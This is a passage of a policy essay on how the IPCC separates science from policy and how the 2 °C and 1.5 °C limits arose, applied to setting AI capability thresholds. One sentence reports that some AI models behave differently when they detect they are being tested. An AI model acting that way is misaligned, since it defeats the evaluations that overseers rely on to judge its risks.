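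At the last stage, governments must approve the summary for policymakers line by line and by consensus, but they accept the underlying chapters without line-by-line approval. The IPCC made line-by-line approval a formal rule for all its reports in June 1993. If governments can't reach consensus, scientific disagreements go in the report itself and policy disagreements go in the record of the meeting, under paragraph 10 of the Principles.

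The sessions can be chaotic. At Sundsvall in Sweden in 1990, according to a British diplomat whom Agrawala quotes, most delegates ended up on the front podium at four in the morning to "shout at each other". Predictably, island states want stronger warnings, and oil producers want more emphasis on uncertainty. Rich countries prefer to discuss developing countries' future emissions, while developing countries prefer to discuss rich countries' past emissions. Agrawala considers these emphases equally defensible scientifically. That is fair for the dispute over past and future emissions, but it may be generous to the oil producers.

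The benefit of this procedure is that governments find it harder to disown the result. *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues, 2025) credits it with securing political support from all 195 member governments, but warns that it is slow and can soften a summary's emphasis. Agrawala suggested replacing consensus with a large majority, so that one or two governments could no longer hold up the rest. He wanted to keep the plenary because it is often the only place where developing countries can ask whether authors took their experts' comments seriously.

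Authors also have what people often call a veto over wording that contradicts the chapters, though the written procedures are milder than that word suggests. When governments approve a summary, they affirm that it is consistent with the full report, and they may ask the coordinating lead authors to help them check. In practice, it is difficult for delegates to insist on a sentence when the scientists beside them say it is wrong. But authors have no comparable power to keep a true statement that governments want to delete.

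### The 2014 approval of Working Group III's summary

Governments used that gap heavily in Berlin in April 2014, when they met to approve Working Group III's summary on cutting emissions. The draft included charts that grouped countries by income and showed each group's emissions. Emissions had grown fastest among upper-middle-income countries, which include China. Several delegations objected, and the governments removed the material on these groupings from the summary, though it remained in the underlying report.

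The delegations were worried about how other governments would use the charts, though no one had shown that the charts were wrong. The 1992 convention divides countries into developed and developing and places greater obligations on the developed ones, and in 2014 governments were negotiating the treaty that became the Paris Agreement. The authors had not recommended a new way of dividing up the obligations, but negotiators could see that governments might use a chart with four income groups to argue for one.

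Two groups of the report's authors drew different lessons in *Science* that July. David Victor and two co-authors regretted the loss of information that policymakers needed. They wanted social scientists to have more independence from the approval process and to develop better ways of classifying countries. Navroz Dubash and two co-authors replied, in effect, that no way of classifying countries is neutral. Sorting them by present income, for example, draws attention to recent growth, while sorting them by cumulative emissions draws attention to historical responsibility. Dubash's group wanted authors and governments to discuss such implications before the final session.

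Dubash and his co-authors explain the dispute better, but their remedy is less convincing. A government that dislikes a chart in April would probably have disliked it the previous autumn too, and would have had more time to have it removed. An alternative is to print several groupings side by side, so that no single one looks official.

An AI panel would face a similar problem if it published a chart sorting developers or countries by how close they were to a capability threshold. Governments do not approve either AI panel's text, so they could not force the panel to delete the chart. But the governments concerned would not have accepted the chart either, so they could dismiss it as the opinion of a few experts.

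### Calibrated language

IPCC authors also control how firmly they state each finding, and for this they use a fixed vocabulary. Where they can estimate a probability, they choose from these terms:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | At least 99% |
| Very likely | At least 90% |
| Likely | At least 66% |
| About as likely as not | Between 33% and 66% |
| Unlikely | At most 33% |
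| Very unlikely | At most 10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | At most 1% |

The ranges overlap, so "likely" covers any probability of at least 66%, including those above 90%. Authors can also use optional terms, such as "extremely likely" for at least 95%.

Authors rate their confidence in a finding on a separate scale, which runs from very low to very high and is not a probability. They rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency, and the agreement among studies and experts as low, medium or high. They then combine the two ratings to set the confidence level. This addresses Agrawala's complaint that readers of the first two assessments often couldn't tell whether a finding on impacts or responses was uncertain because data were missing or because experts disagreed. A government can pay for more data if data are missing, but it may have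 to accept disagreement among experts.

The vocabulary also lets readers see roughly how much scientists' certainty about a finding changes over time. In 1995 the IPCC wrote that the balance of evidence suggested a "discernible human influence" on climate. In 2001 it said it was "likely" that greenhouse gases had caused most of the recent warming, and in 2007 it raised this to "very likely." By 2013 it considered human influence "extremely likely" to be the main cause.

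IPCC authors use the terms widely, including for findings that almost nobody disputes, although Bommasani describes them as a way of expressing uncertainty when authors can't reach consensus. This wide use makes them suitable for the claims behind a capability threshold. A panel might report that a model "likely" gives novices meaningful help with a biological weapon, with medium confidence because the trials agree but are few. Readers would then know how sure the panel was, but they would still have to decide whether a 66% chance was enough to restrict the model.

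Calibrated terms don't help with findings that authors leave out, and a panel that avoids prescription can still mislead people by being too cautious. In the physical science volume of the fourth assessment, the authors excluded some more extreme projections of sea-level rise as too uncertain. Critics whom Mahony cites thought this a disservice to anyone responsible for a coastline, who would want to know about a rise of several metres even if it was improbable. Other researchers examined a range of IPCC projections and found that the panel tends to "err on the side of least drama".

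### Whether a relevant report can be neutral

Mahony cites the philosophers Joyce Havstad and Matthew Brown, who think the IPCC cannot be policy-neutral as it promises. They argued in 2017 that the claim to neutrality is seriously misleading and has damaged the IPCC's reputation. On their account, the IPCC doesn't tell governments what to do, but it does convey that they need to do something and that they have a range of options. Doing nothing is also a policy, and the reports plainly count against it.

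The same difficulty arises with other policies. Suppose researchers find that a ten-year delay in cutting emissions would make a certain temperature limit impossible to meet. Anyone who cares about that limit then has a reason to oppose the delay. A report can be relevant to policy only if its findings give someone a reason to prefer one policy to another.

The best reply is to adopt a weaker standard of neutrality. Havstad and Brown want to keep the word and look for a reading of it that fits what the IPCC does. On one such reading, authors describe consequences and leave readers to supply the goals. The report may then count heavily against a policy, but only for readers whose goals the policy would defeat. Working Group III conceded this in 1990, when it wrote that its information might "suggest" an option. On this reading, the norm is coherent and rules out much less than the slogan implies.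 It would allow an AI panel to write that a given capability threshold is too high for a government with a stated risk tolerance.

This reply does not address the choice of what to study. Mahony points out that economic growth is a default goal in most public policy, and that modellers have only begun to explore scenarios that question it. Critics would call the IPCC political if it gave such scenarios more space, but ignoring them would implicitly favor growth. The economist Ottmar Edenhofer, who co-chaired Working Group III in 2014, and the philosopher Martin Kowarsch want assessments to cover a wider range of goals and values. This would reduce the problem, but no report can include every possible goal.

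Reactions to the IPCC's "burning embers" diagram, its nearest equivalent to a chart of capability thresholds, show how little agreement there is on where neutrality ends. Working Group II introduced the diagram, in which bars change colour as rising temperatures bring more severe impacts, in its part of the 2001 assessment. The group wanted to help governments judge what counts as "dangerous" interference with the climate, a term from the 1992 convention, without making the judgement for them. A reviewer for the US government thought that even implying the evidence could support such a judgement came far too close to prescription. Other reviewers thought the diagram put the onset of danger too late.

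The dispute continued in later assessments. A US reviewer of the 2007 version called the approach almost "theological", while a German reviewer wanted the authors to engage more closely with 2 °C as a limit. For the fifth assessment, the authors drafted a version that referred to both 1.5 °C and 2 °C, which governments were already discussing. At the approval session Britain, supported by Slovenia, proposed removing all the dotted lines from the diagram so that it would appear scientifically neutral.

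Mahony concludes that there is no universal boundary between science and policy for the IPCC, and that authors and governments have to renegotiate it as circumstances change. The dispute over the embers diagram supports his conclusion, since officials from one democracy found the chapter too political and officials from another found much the same chapter not political enough. At the IPCC, governments must settle such disputes in a meeting before publication. Experts working on the International AI Safety Report or serving on the UN's AI panel have to guess where governments would draw the boundary, and they learn whether they were right only after publication.

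## How the 2 °C and 1.5 °C limits were set without an IPCC recommendation

Politicians were already using the 2 °C limit when reviewers argued over how closely the IPCC should engage with it. European ministers had adopted it in 1996, and in the Paris Agreement of 2015 governments added a more ambitious limit of 1.5 °C. The IPCC recommended neither limit. Its authors supplied evidence at most stages, but other people decided how much warming was too much.

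### The origins of 2 °C

In the 1970s, before the IPCC existed, the Yale economist William Nordhaus mentioned two degrees in a pair of papers, according to Carbon Brief's *Two degrees*. He wrote that warming of more than two or three degrees above the average of the time would take the climate outside the range of the last several hundred thousand years. Carlo and Julia Jaeger, whom Skeptical Science quotes, call this "perhaps the first suggestion" of two degrees as a critical limit. That seems generous, since Nordhaus made the remark in passing and did not say what harm would begin at two degrees. *History of the 2°C climate target* (Randalls, 2010) traces the target to rules of thumb like this one, which scientists and economists developed from the 1970s to guide policy.

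In 1995 the German Advisory Council on Global Change (WBGU) used a similar observation to recommend a limit. German politicians had asked the council for guidelines on protecting the climate, so its members, unlike IPCC authors, were expected to make recommendations. The physicist Hans Joachim Schellnhuber led the work. The council took the warmest global average of the geological period that shaped today's environment, which it put at 16.1 °C, and added half a degree of tolerance. The resulting limit, 16.6 °C, was about 1.3 °C above the average at the time and about 2 °C above the pre-industrial average.

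The past temperatures were uncertain findings, but treating past experience as the boundary of what is tolerable was a value judgement, and so was the extra half degree. Pielke's *The Two Degree Temperature Target is Arbitrary and Untethered* traces the figure in the Paris Agreement directly to this 1995 statement. He is right that the number is arbitrary in one sense, because a margin of 0.3 or 0.8 degrees would have been about as easy to defend. But the council gave a reason for its limit that critics could examine and reject, and most AI developers have not done the same for their risk tolerance. Schellnhuber himself has since said that exceeding the limit would not end the world at once, and that staying below it would not guarantee safety.

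On June 25 and 26, 1996, the European Union's environment ministers, including Germany's Angela Merkel, met and agreed that global average temperatures "should not exceed 2 degrees above pre-industrial level" (quoted in DeSmog, 2022). Hong Kong Observatory's *What is the "2°C Target"?* attributes the decision to impact studies in the IPCC's second assessment, published the year before. That explanation is probably incomplete. The IPCC had described the possible effects of warming, but the number had come from the WBGU, and the ministers made it policy.

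The ministers also concluded that carbon dioxide concentrations "lower than 550 ppm" (parts per million) should "therefore" guide efforts to limit emissions. As a ceiling, 550 ppm turned out to be far too lenient. In the IPCC's 2014 scenarios, a likely chance of staying below 2 °C required 430 to 480 ppm in 2100, even with other greenhouse gases included in the count. Researchers could correct the concentration because it was a claim about what the 2 °C limit required, but they could not correct the limit itself in the same way, and it remained in place.

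### The reasons-for-concern diagram

The 1992 convention doesn't specify the temperature at which "dangerous" interference with the climate begins. In 2001, IPCC authors divided this question into five "reasons for concern", each a kind of harm with its own bar in the burning embers diagram. As Smith, Schneider and colleagues (2009) explain in *Assessing dangerous climate change through an update of the Intergovernmental Panel*, the vertical axis shows warming above the 1990 level. A bar is white where risks are low, yellow where some systems suffer, and red where the harm is substantial and more widespread or severe.

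| Reason for concern | Examples | Warming above 1990 at which risks became substantial (2001 version) |
|---|---|---|
| Unique and threatened systems | Coral reefs, tropical glaciers, small island states | 1–2 °C |
| Extreme weather events | Heat waves, floods, droughts | 1–2 °C |
| Distribution of impacts | Greater harm to some regions and populations than to others | From 2–3 °C |
| Aggregate damages | Total monetary losses, lives affected | From 2–3 °C |
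| Large-scale discontinuities | Loss of the Greenland ice sheet, collapse of an ocean current | Above 4–5 °C |

Each bar combines several measures of harm using expert judgement. The bars are not combined or ranked, and no line across the diagram marks where danger starts. A government that cares most about coral reefs can therefore infer a much lower limit from the same evidence than one that cares most about total economic damage. Smith and colleagues describe similar restraint in a later assessment. The assessors applied only six of their seven criteria for deciding which vulnerabilities were "key", among them the size, timing and reversibility of the harm. They left out the importance of the system at risk, which they considered a subjective judgement for decision-makers.

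The diagram still did not show that 2 °C was safe. The European limit of 2 °C above pre-industrial temperatures is about 1.4 °C above the level of the 1990s, which is within the range where the first two bars turned red. A minister who read the diagram carefully in 2001 could have seen that the limit would not protect every reef or island.

The IPCC's fourth assessment, in 2007, kept the five reasons in the text but left out the diagram. The relevant chapter's authors told Mahony that they were at first reluctant to reuse a framework from the previous assessment. Late in the writing, some of them decided to update the diagram and brought it to the approval session. Because the chapter itself did not include a version of the diagram, delegations could object on procedural grounds. Stephen Schneider, one of the chapter's coordinating lead authors, recalled that "four fossil fuel dependent countries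 accepted the text but refused the figure" because it was "too much of a judgment". The journalist Andrew Revkin, quoted in Grist, named the main opponents as the United States, China, Russia and Saudi Arabia.

Some scientists also thought the coloured bars too vague or subjective, according to *Climate ‘Embers’ Burning Brighter* (2009), and Mahony found doubts among the leaders of Working Group II, so the opposition was more than plain censorship. Still, governments had approved much the same judgements in words. The picture most likely met more opposition because anyone could see from it roughly where a limit might go, whereas the text took some work to interpret.

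Smith and colleagues, most of whom had written the chapter, published the updated diagram in a journal two years later. Its red areas now began at lower temperatures. Risks from extreme weather, for example, became substantial at just under 1 °C above the 1990 level. The researchers warned readers not to equate any colour with "dangerous" interference, because deciding what is dangerous is a value judgement.

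Other people added thresholds to the chart anyway. Schneider and his colleague Michael Mastrandrea had already marked the point where each bar of the 2001 version began to turn red and joined the points up as thresholds of dangerous climate change. They then calculated that climate policy could reduce the probability of danger from about 45% to near zero. A synthesis of a scientific conference held before the 2009 Copenhagen summit showed a "2 °C guardrail" across the bars. *Threshold, budget and deadline* (Asayama, 2021) points out that some readers took the colours for exact thresholds even though they were blurred on purpose. An AI panel that published a similar chart of capabilities should expect people to add thresholds to it or read exact ones into it.

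### Copenhagen and Cancún

At Copenhagen in December 2009, political leaders wrote of "the scientific view" that warming should stay below 2 °C. The IPCC had not expressed that view, and its 2007 assessment had only described the risks at several levels of warming. The leaders attributed their own judgment about the limit to scientists.

Negotiators were more careful at Cancún a year later. They cited science, and the IPCC's fourth assessment in particular, as showing that deep cuts in emissions were necessary "with a view to" keeping warming below 2 °C (reproduced in UNFCCC, *Report on the structured expert dialogue on the 2013–2015 review*, 2015). On a strict reading, governments had chosen the goal and the IPCC had shown what it required, but few members of the public would have read the passage so strictly.

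At Cancún, governments also agreed to review periodically whether 2 °C was adequate and to consider strengthening it, possibly to 1.5 °C. By 2015, more than 100 countries supported the 1.5 °C limit. Governments needed further advice from scientists for the review.

### The Structured Expert Dialogue

From June 2013 to February 2015, more than 70 experts, 30 of them from the IPCC, met government delegates face to face in the UN climate convention's Structured Expert Dialogue. The experts gave presentations and then gave over 330 answers to about 260 questions.

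Delegates asked what level of impact was still "safe". The experts replied that this depended on the scale, frequency and severity of the impact and involved a value judgement. They said the warming at the time, about 0.85 °C, could be unsafe for a village or a species that already faced severe impacts.

Comparing 1.5 °C with 2 °C was harder, because the IPCC's fifth assessment had mostly rated risks at 2 °C and 4 °C. IPCC experts improvised a measure they called a unit of risk, meaning a step from one risk level to the next, such as from low to medium. Key risks were on average half a unit higher at 2 °C than at 1.5 °C. This comparison is crude, because the average treats a step in the risk to coral reefs as equal to a step in the risk of famine. The experts also listed benefits of the lower limit, for instance that up to half of coral reefs might survive and sea-level rise might stay below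 one metre. But mitigation would cost more, and countries would depend more heavily on removing carbon dioxide from the air.

The two officials who ran the Dialogue then wrote a report with ten messages, which one of them later listed for the IPCC (Fischlin, 2016). They said governments should treat 2 °C as "a defence line that needs to be stringently defended", with less warming preferable, rather than as a "guardrail" below which everyone is safe. They admitted that the science on 1.5 °C was less robust, but still wanted to "push the defence line as low as possible".

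This is at least step 4 on the five-step scale from reporting to recommending. The officials wrote as facilitators for the convention, not for the IPCC, and stated that the experts' views did not take precedence over the fifth assessment. This allowed IPCC authors to contribute to advice that the IPCC could not have published itself. The arrangement was honest in that governments had asked for a judgement on the adequacy of their goal, and the report identified who was making it. But it made it harder to distinguish answering a question about impacts from advising on a limit. Some experts, for example, told delegates that the difficulty of predicting risks was a reason to adopt a stricter target.

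Governments disagreed about what to do with the result. At talks in Bonn in June 2015, some warned against picking and choosing from the findings, according to Chiew's *2013-2015 review*. The Third World Network reported that China and Saudi Arabia questioned whether there should be a substantive decision at all. In *Short Paper on the UNFCCC Structured Expert Dialogue on the 2013–2015 Review*, however, Schleussner, Schaeffer and Hare (2015) considered the report indispensable for assessing the goal.

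### The Paris Agreement and the 2018 report

In Paris that December, governments agreed to hold warming "well below" 2 °C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5 °C (quoted in CICERO, 2017). Negotiators may have taken the phrase "well below" from the Dialogue's facilitators, who had suggested a buffer zone that would keep warming "well below 2 °C". The compromise left the exact limit open. It also depended on having a simple quantity to negotiate about. In the Potsdam Institute's *Controlled implosion of fossil industries and explosive renewables development* (2016), Schellnhuber says the temperature limit let every delegation argue for the number it preferred, which he thinks would have been hard to imagine with ocean heat content or rates of change.

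Governments thus adopted 1.5 °C as an aspiration before anyone had assessed it thoroughly. The facilitators had already called for a more robust assessment of that limit, and in the decision that accompanied the Agreement, governments invited the IPCC to deliver a special report in 2018 on the impacts of 1.5 °C of warming and the emission pathways that would lead to it. Meanwhile, *Science and policy characteristics of the Paris Agreement temperature goal* (Schleussner, Rogelj and colleagues, 2016) found discernible differences between the impacts of 1.5 °C and 2 °C.

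In the 2018 report, IPCC authors set the two limits side by side:

| Consequence | At 1.5 °C | At 2 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Further decline of coral reefs | 70–90% | More than 99% |
| Arctic summers without sea ice | About one per century | At least one per decade |
| Sea-level rise by 2100 | About 10 cm less than at 2 °C | About 10 cm more than at 1.5 °C |
| Year by which carbon dioxide emissions reach net zero | Around 2050 | Around 2070 |

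The table's comparison made it very hard to defend 2 °C as a safe limit. It also weakened the case for calling 1.5 °C safe, since the Dialogue's experts had hoped that up to half of the reefs might survive at that level. But the table doesn't determine which limit to choose, because someone still has to weigh reefs and coastlines against the cost of reaching net zero two decades earlier.

The IPCC's 2018 report *Global Warming of 1.5 °C* did not recommend that limit, but many people thought it had recommended the limit and set a deadline. The report said that emissions would have to fall by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030 to keep warming to 1.5 °C. Asayama describes how activists and politicians turned this into the slogan "we have only 12 years", although scientists objected that it was misleading. He argues that the IPCC steers debate through the concepts it supplies even when it prescribes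 nothing. He seems right about this influence, but it would be unfair to blame the IPCC for every slogan, and leaving out the 2030 figure would have made the report less useful to governments that wanted to meet the limit.

### Whether scientists ever defended 2 °C

As governments gathered in Paris, Knutti, Rogelj and two other climate scientists disputed the common belief that science had identified 2 °C as safe. They wrote in *A scientific critique of the two-degree climate change target* that "no scientific assessment ever defended or recommended a particular target". They described 2 °C as a political consensus about what seemed both achievable and tolerable, and compared choosing it to agreeing on a single speed limit for all roads.

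They found little empirical evidence of a single global threshold that separates a safe world from a dangerous one, although some local systems have clear thresholds. If a global threshold exists, nobody yet knows where it is. They also argued that choosing a limit involves values. Risks vary from place to place, so a global limit based on the average would leave many people living dangerously, while the world had probably already passed any limit that would avoid every serious risk. In their view, science can show what follows from each choice but can't determine which one is right.

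Their historical claim is true of the IPCC but too sweeping if it covers all scientific advice. The WBGU's members were scientists, and they recommended a temperature limit and argued for it, as did the contributors to the 1990 Stockholm report. No assessment panel with a mandate from the world's governments ever endorsed the number, though politicians benefited from the impression that one had.

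Knutti and colleagues also thought the dispute between 1.5 °C and 2 °C was moot, because both limits required very similar decisions at the time. "We need to agree how to start, not where to end mitigation," they wrote. That was reasonable for the first few years of cuts but less so for investments that last decades, since the lower limit requires the same technologies sooner. Their stronger point was that the 2 °C target had helped to anchor discussions but had not triggered the necessary emissions cuts, a failure that is possible whoever recommends the limit.

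### What carries over to AI

The climate limits show that governments can adopt a number that a scientific panel has not recommended. A smaller advisory body proposed 2 °C, politicians adopted it, and the IPCC later assessed what it would mean. An AI panel could likewise leave others to propose a threshold by showing how several kinds of harm grow with capability, much as the IPCC's "reasons for concern" show how risks grow with temperature. However, the comparison fails in one respect, because capability is not the same kind of variable as temperature.

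Knutti and colleagues consider temperature the best available target because it comes close to meeting four requirements. It relates to the harms people want to avoid, scientists can measure it accurately for both the present and the past, they understand how human activity changes it, and it is easy to communicate. No measure of AI capability does nearly as well. The time horizon is easy to explain, but it mostly reflects software tasks and is a poor guide to whether a model could help with biological weapons. Its record covers a few years, whereas thermometer records of global temperature go back to about 1850. Some AI models also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, a problem that doesn't arise in measuring temperature.

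An AI panel would therefore probably need separate thresholds for biology, cybersecurity and other domains. Climate scientists also looked at more specific targets, such as limits on local impacts, but Knutti and colleagues warn that these have greater uncertainty and poorer records. Several thresholds would also make bargaining harder. Delegations in Paris could argue over half a degree, but it is hard to see how AI negotiators would trade a score on a hacking benchmark against a number of completed laboratory steps.

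Responsibility is easier to assign for an AI capability threshold than for a temperature limit, because a particular model crosses the threshold and its developer is usually known. Warming results from everyone's emissions, so agreeing on 2 °C left open who had to cut by how much, and governments have argued about this ever since. But being able to identify the developer also makes it more awkward for a panel to suggest a threshold, since most of the burden would fall on a handful of companies.

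Climate policy and AI also move at different speeds. The Paris Agreement came twenty years after the WBGU's proposal, and the IPCC's full comparison of the two limits came three years after that. AI developers replace their leading models within months. Some mistakes may also be harder to undo with AI, because a developer that has published a model's weights can't recall the copies. Warming that overshoots a limit can in principle be brought back down by removing enough carbon dioxide from the air, though at great expense and after some irreversible damage.

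Finally, the IPCC's evidence went to governments that had agreed on the question in the 1992 convention and could answer it at the treaty's regular conferences. The UN's AI panel reports to the General Assembly, but no treaty obliges the members to decide what level of AI capability is dangerous. Even without a treaty, governments could question the panel's experts as thoroughly as delegates questioned the IPCC's. So far, the panel's co-chairs have briefed the General Assembly on a report they had not yet published, whereas the climate dialogue held five meetings over 20 months, most of them after the assessment they discussed was finished.

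## Which parts of a threshold science can supply

When climate delegates asked which impacts were still "safe", the experts told them that the answer was partly a value judgement. A capability threshold also combines evidence with values, in proportions that differ across its five parts.

| Part of the threshold | What evidence can supply | What evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of ability | Whether a test tracks the ability in question | Which abilities deserve a threshold |
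| Link to the probability of harm | An estimate, usually a range, for each level of ability | How much proof to require before relying on it |
| Severity of the harm | Likely deaths, injuries and damage | How to weigh deaths against money or rights |
| Risk tolerance | What people have accepted elsewhere | What they ought to accept here |
| Response at the line | How much risk a safeguard removes, and its cost | Whether the safety is worth the cost, and who should pay |

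Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, recommend that companies define a risk threshold, use it to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. Their reason is that estimates of AI risk, though more directly tied to harm, are highly unreliable, whereas testers can evaluate a model's abilities with much less uncertainty. The computing power used to train a model is easier still to measure, and the EU AI Act uses a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations to single out models for closer scrutiny, but computing power is a much poorer guide to harm. A capability threshold is therefore a substitute for a limit on risk, and someone has to show that it is a good one.

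Analysts connect ability with harm by building a risk model, which maps the steps from what an AI system can do to the damage that results. In one method, described by Jackson and colleagues, analysts divide an attack into steps and use past incidents to estimate how often people attempt it without AI and how often they succeed. Experts then judge how much a given benchmark score would raise each figure, and a simulation combines their answers into a range for the expected annual damage. The method relies heavily on expert opinion because a benchmark can show that an ability exists but not how likely anyone is to misuse it.

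Koessler and colleagues thought in 2024 that companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm and neglected how likely that harm was. This can make a threshold too strict, for instance if the people who would misuse a model can't get access to it. A panel would find it hard to judge likelihood better on its own, because companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments hold the intelligence on would-be attackers and on society's weak points.

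Estimating severity takes both facts and moral judgement. Epidemiologists can estimate how many people a pathogen might kill, but they can't establish how much economic growth is worth one life. Someone also has to decide which harms count. Koessler and colleagues point out that a threshold covering only harm within twelve months leaves out a biological weapon that takes several years to develop.

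The evidence on how much risk to tolerate consists mainly of what regulators have accepted in other industries. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Britain's nuclear regulator considers a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the acceptable yearly probability ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and the country. Part of that gap comes from comparing different activities, such as transporting dangerous substances in Britain and operating fixed installations in Switzerland. But no measurement could show which figure is right, and Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to have copied their limits from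 someone else.

### A rule for placing the line

A simple rule shows how the five parts fit together. Let *x* be a model's measured ability and *p(x)* the probability that a model with that ability causes a certain harm in a given year. *L* is the loss if the harm occurs, *r* is the share of the risk that a restriction removes, and *C* is the yearly cost of the restriction, including any benefits people forgo. The restriction prevents an expected loss of *r* × *p(x)* × *L*, so it is worth imposing when

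*r* × *p(x)* × *L* > *C*.

The two sides are equal at the critical probability

*p\** = *C* / (*rL*).

The capability threshold is the level of ability at which *p(x)* reaches *p\**. In this rule, tolerance follows from how much the decision-maker minds the loss and the cost, so it is not a separate number.

In an invented example, a restriction costs $10 billion a year and halves the risk of an attack that would kill a million people. One government values each life at $10 million, so *L* is $10 trillion and *p\** is $10 billion divided by $5 trillion, or 0.2%. A second government values each life at $1 million, so *L* is $1 trillion and *p\** is 2%. Both accept a panel's estimate that *p(x)* is 0.05% for models with a time horizon of 8 hours and rises in proportion to the horizon. The first government should restrict models from 32 hours, where *p(x)* reaches 0.2%, and the second from 320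 hours, where it reaches 2%.

The same evidence therefore gives thresholds that differ by a factor of ten. A panel that recommended a threshold of 32 hours would in effect be valuing each life at $10 million, even if it never mentioned the value of a life.

The distance between the lines also depends on the shape of *p(x)*, which is a scientific question. If the probability rose with the square of the horizon, the two governments would draw their lines at 16 and about 51 hours. If it jumped from almost nothing to 5% at a particular horizon, both would draw the line just before the jump, despite their disagreement. A panel could then name the line with hardly any moral judgement. But climate researchers found little evidence of such a jump for global temperature, and a panel would need evidence of one in AI before it used this argument.

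Mistakes about the evidence can matter as much as disagreements about values. If the true probability at 8 hours were 0.005% instead of 0.05%, both governments' thresholds would rise tenfold, so a panel that made the estimate more accurate would help both.

The threshold also depends on the response it triggers. Suppose that companies could run simple filters for $100 million a year and remove a tenth of the risk. For the government that values a life at $10 million, *p\** for the filters is 0.01%, which models reach at a horizon of 1.6 hours. Asking at what level a model becomes dangerous therefore makes little sense without saying what should happen at that level. A sensible government might set several thresholds, with cheap precautions starting early and expensive ones much later.

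The rule itself makes moral assumptions. It treats a one-in-a-thousand chance of a million deaths as equal to a thousand certain deaths, and some regulators disagree. According to Koessler and colleagues, the Dutch nuclear industry's limit on the annual probability of an accident is 1 in 100,000 if it kills 10 people, 1 in 10 million if it kills 100, and 1 in a billion if it kills 1,000. Each tenfold increase in deaths lowers the acceptable probability a hundredfold, whereas the simple rule would lower it only tenfold. If a government followed the Dutch pattern and tolerated a 2% chance of a $1 trillion loss, it would tolerate only a 0.02% chance of a loss ten times as large. In the invented example, its threshold for the larger loss would be 3.2 hours instead of 32.

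The rule also adds up losses regardless of who suffers them. American oil and gas facilities, by contrast, must meet stricter limits where they endanger people in schools, hospitals and prisons. Someone who thinks people shouldn't bear serious risks for other people's profit might reject the calculation altogether, and better estimates of *p(x)* would not change their mind.

Koessler and colleagues conclude that regulators are the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds. They are comparing regulators with companies, which have less legitimacy and worse incentives because much of the harm would fall on others. A scientific panel doesn't sell models, so the concern about incentives hardly applies to it, but the concern about legitimacy still does because nobody elected its members to decide how to value lives.

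### Whether scientists can leave the values to governments

*The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) challenges the division of labour the rule suggests, in which scientists estimate *p(x)* and governments decide how much the losses matter. Rudner argued that scientists need values even for their own part of the work, because they have to accept or reject hypotheses that evidence never completely proves. They must decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want strong evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison, but would accept weaker evidence that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

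Statistical tests also require this choice. A researcher who uses the common 5% significance level accepts a one-in-twenty chance of finding an effect when there is none, and the mathematics doesn't require 5% rather than 1%. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had to be that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in that form.

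Jeffrey (1956) argued in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* that if accepting a hypothesis takes a value judgement, scientists should report probabilities instead of accepting hypotheses. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. A doctor who wants to inoculate children needs to be surer that the batch is safe than a vet who wants to inoculate pet monkeys. A scientist who declares the batch safe or unsafe can't serve both of them. Always using the strictest standard doesn't help, because it can reject a batch that is safe enough for the vet. If the scientist reports the probability that the batch is safe, the doctor and the vet can each compare it with their own standard.

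The two governments in the invented example are in the same position as the doctor and the vet. If a panel declares that models become dangerous at 32 hours, it gives a threshold that suits only one government. Publishing *p(x)* instead lets each government work out its own threshold.

Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.2% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.2%, and must have decided that the evidence for it was good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he considered Rudner's point one of the strongest objections to his view and allowed that such difficulties might be fatal to it. He also admitted that ordinary science looks nothing like his proposal, since textbooks print the laws of electromagnetism without probabilities.

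Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, takes up Rudner's objection and says that, to her knowledge, his critics never addressed it. Jeffrey did address it in his closing paragraphs, though not very confidently. Douglas also shows how early in the research the judgements begin. In a study published in 1978, researchers gave rats one of three doses of dioxin, an industrial pollutant, or none. After two years they examined slides of the rats' livers for tumours. Over the next fourteen years, three other groups re-examined the slides and reached different conclusions about how many of the rats had liver cancer.

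In a study of dioxin, a pathologist who is unsure whether a slide shows cancer still has to classify it. Classifying too many doubtful slides as healthy makes dioxin look safer than it is, and classifying too many as cancerous leads to needless regulation. Douglas argues that anyone making such a judgment should consider which mistake would do more harm. In her view, values help scientists decide how much evidence is enough, but don't count as evidence themselves.

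She also doubts that scientists can always attach an error rate to each judgement and carry it through to the result. For example, epidemiologists often take causes of death from death certificates, and nobody knows very well how often the certificates are wrong about rare cancers. Even when scientists have an error rate, someone must decide whether it is accurate enough to use.

Researchers who test AI models face choices much like the pathologist's. Suppose a novice with a model's help completes a laboratory step but uses the wrong quantity of a reagent. The grader has to record a success or a failure, and many such small decisions could change *p(x)* appreciably before a panel reads the study.

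Betz's *In defence of the value free ideal* (2013) offers the most useful reply for a panel. Betz accepts that scientists need values to give an unhedged answer under uncertainty, but he denies that policymakers need unhedged answers. If a slide is ambiguous, researchers can carry both readings through the analysis and report the resulting range. They can also repeat the analysis at several significance levels, or say only that an outcome is possible. Unlike Jeffrey, Betz doesn't insist on probabilities, and he cites the IPCC's guidance for authors, which distinguishes six states of knowledge. In the weakest, scientists barely understand a process and should say so. In others they know only the direction of an effect or its order of magnitude, and in the strongest they can give a full probability distribution.

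Betz thinks scientists can keep weakening a claim until it is as well established as the fact that plutonium is toxic, with too little doubt left to matter to any decision. His motive is democratic, since he wants legitimate institutions, rather than "a handful of experts", to choose a society's goals.

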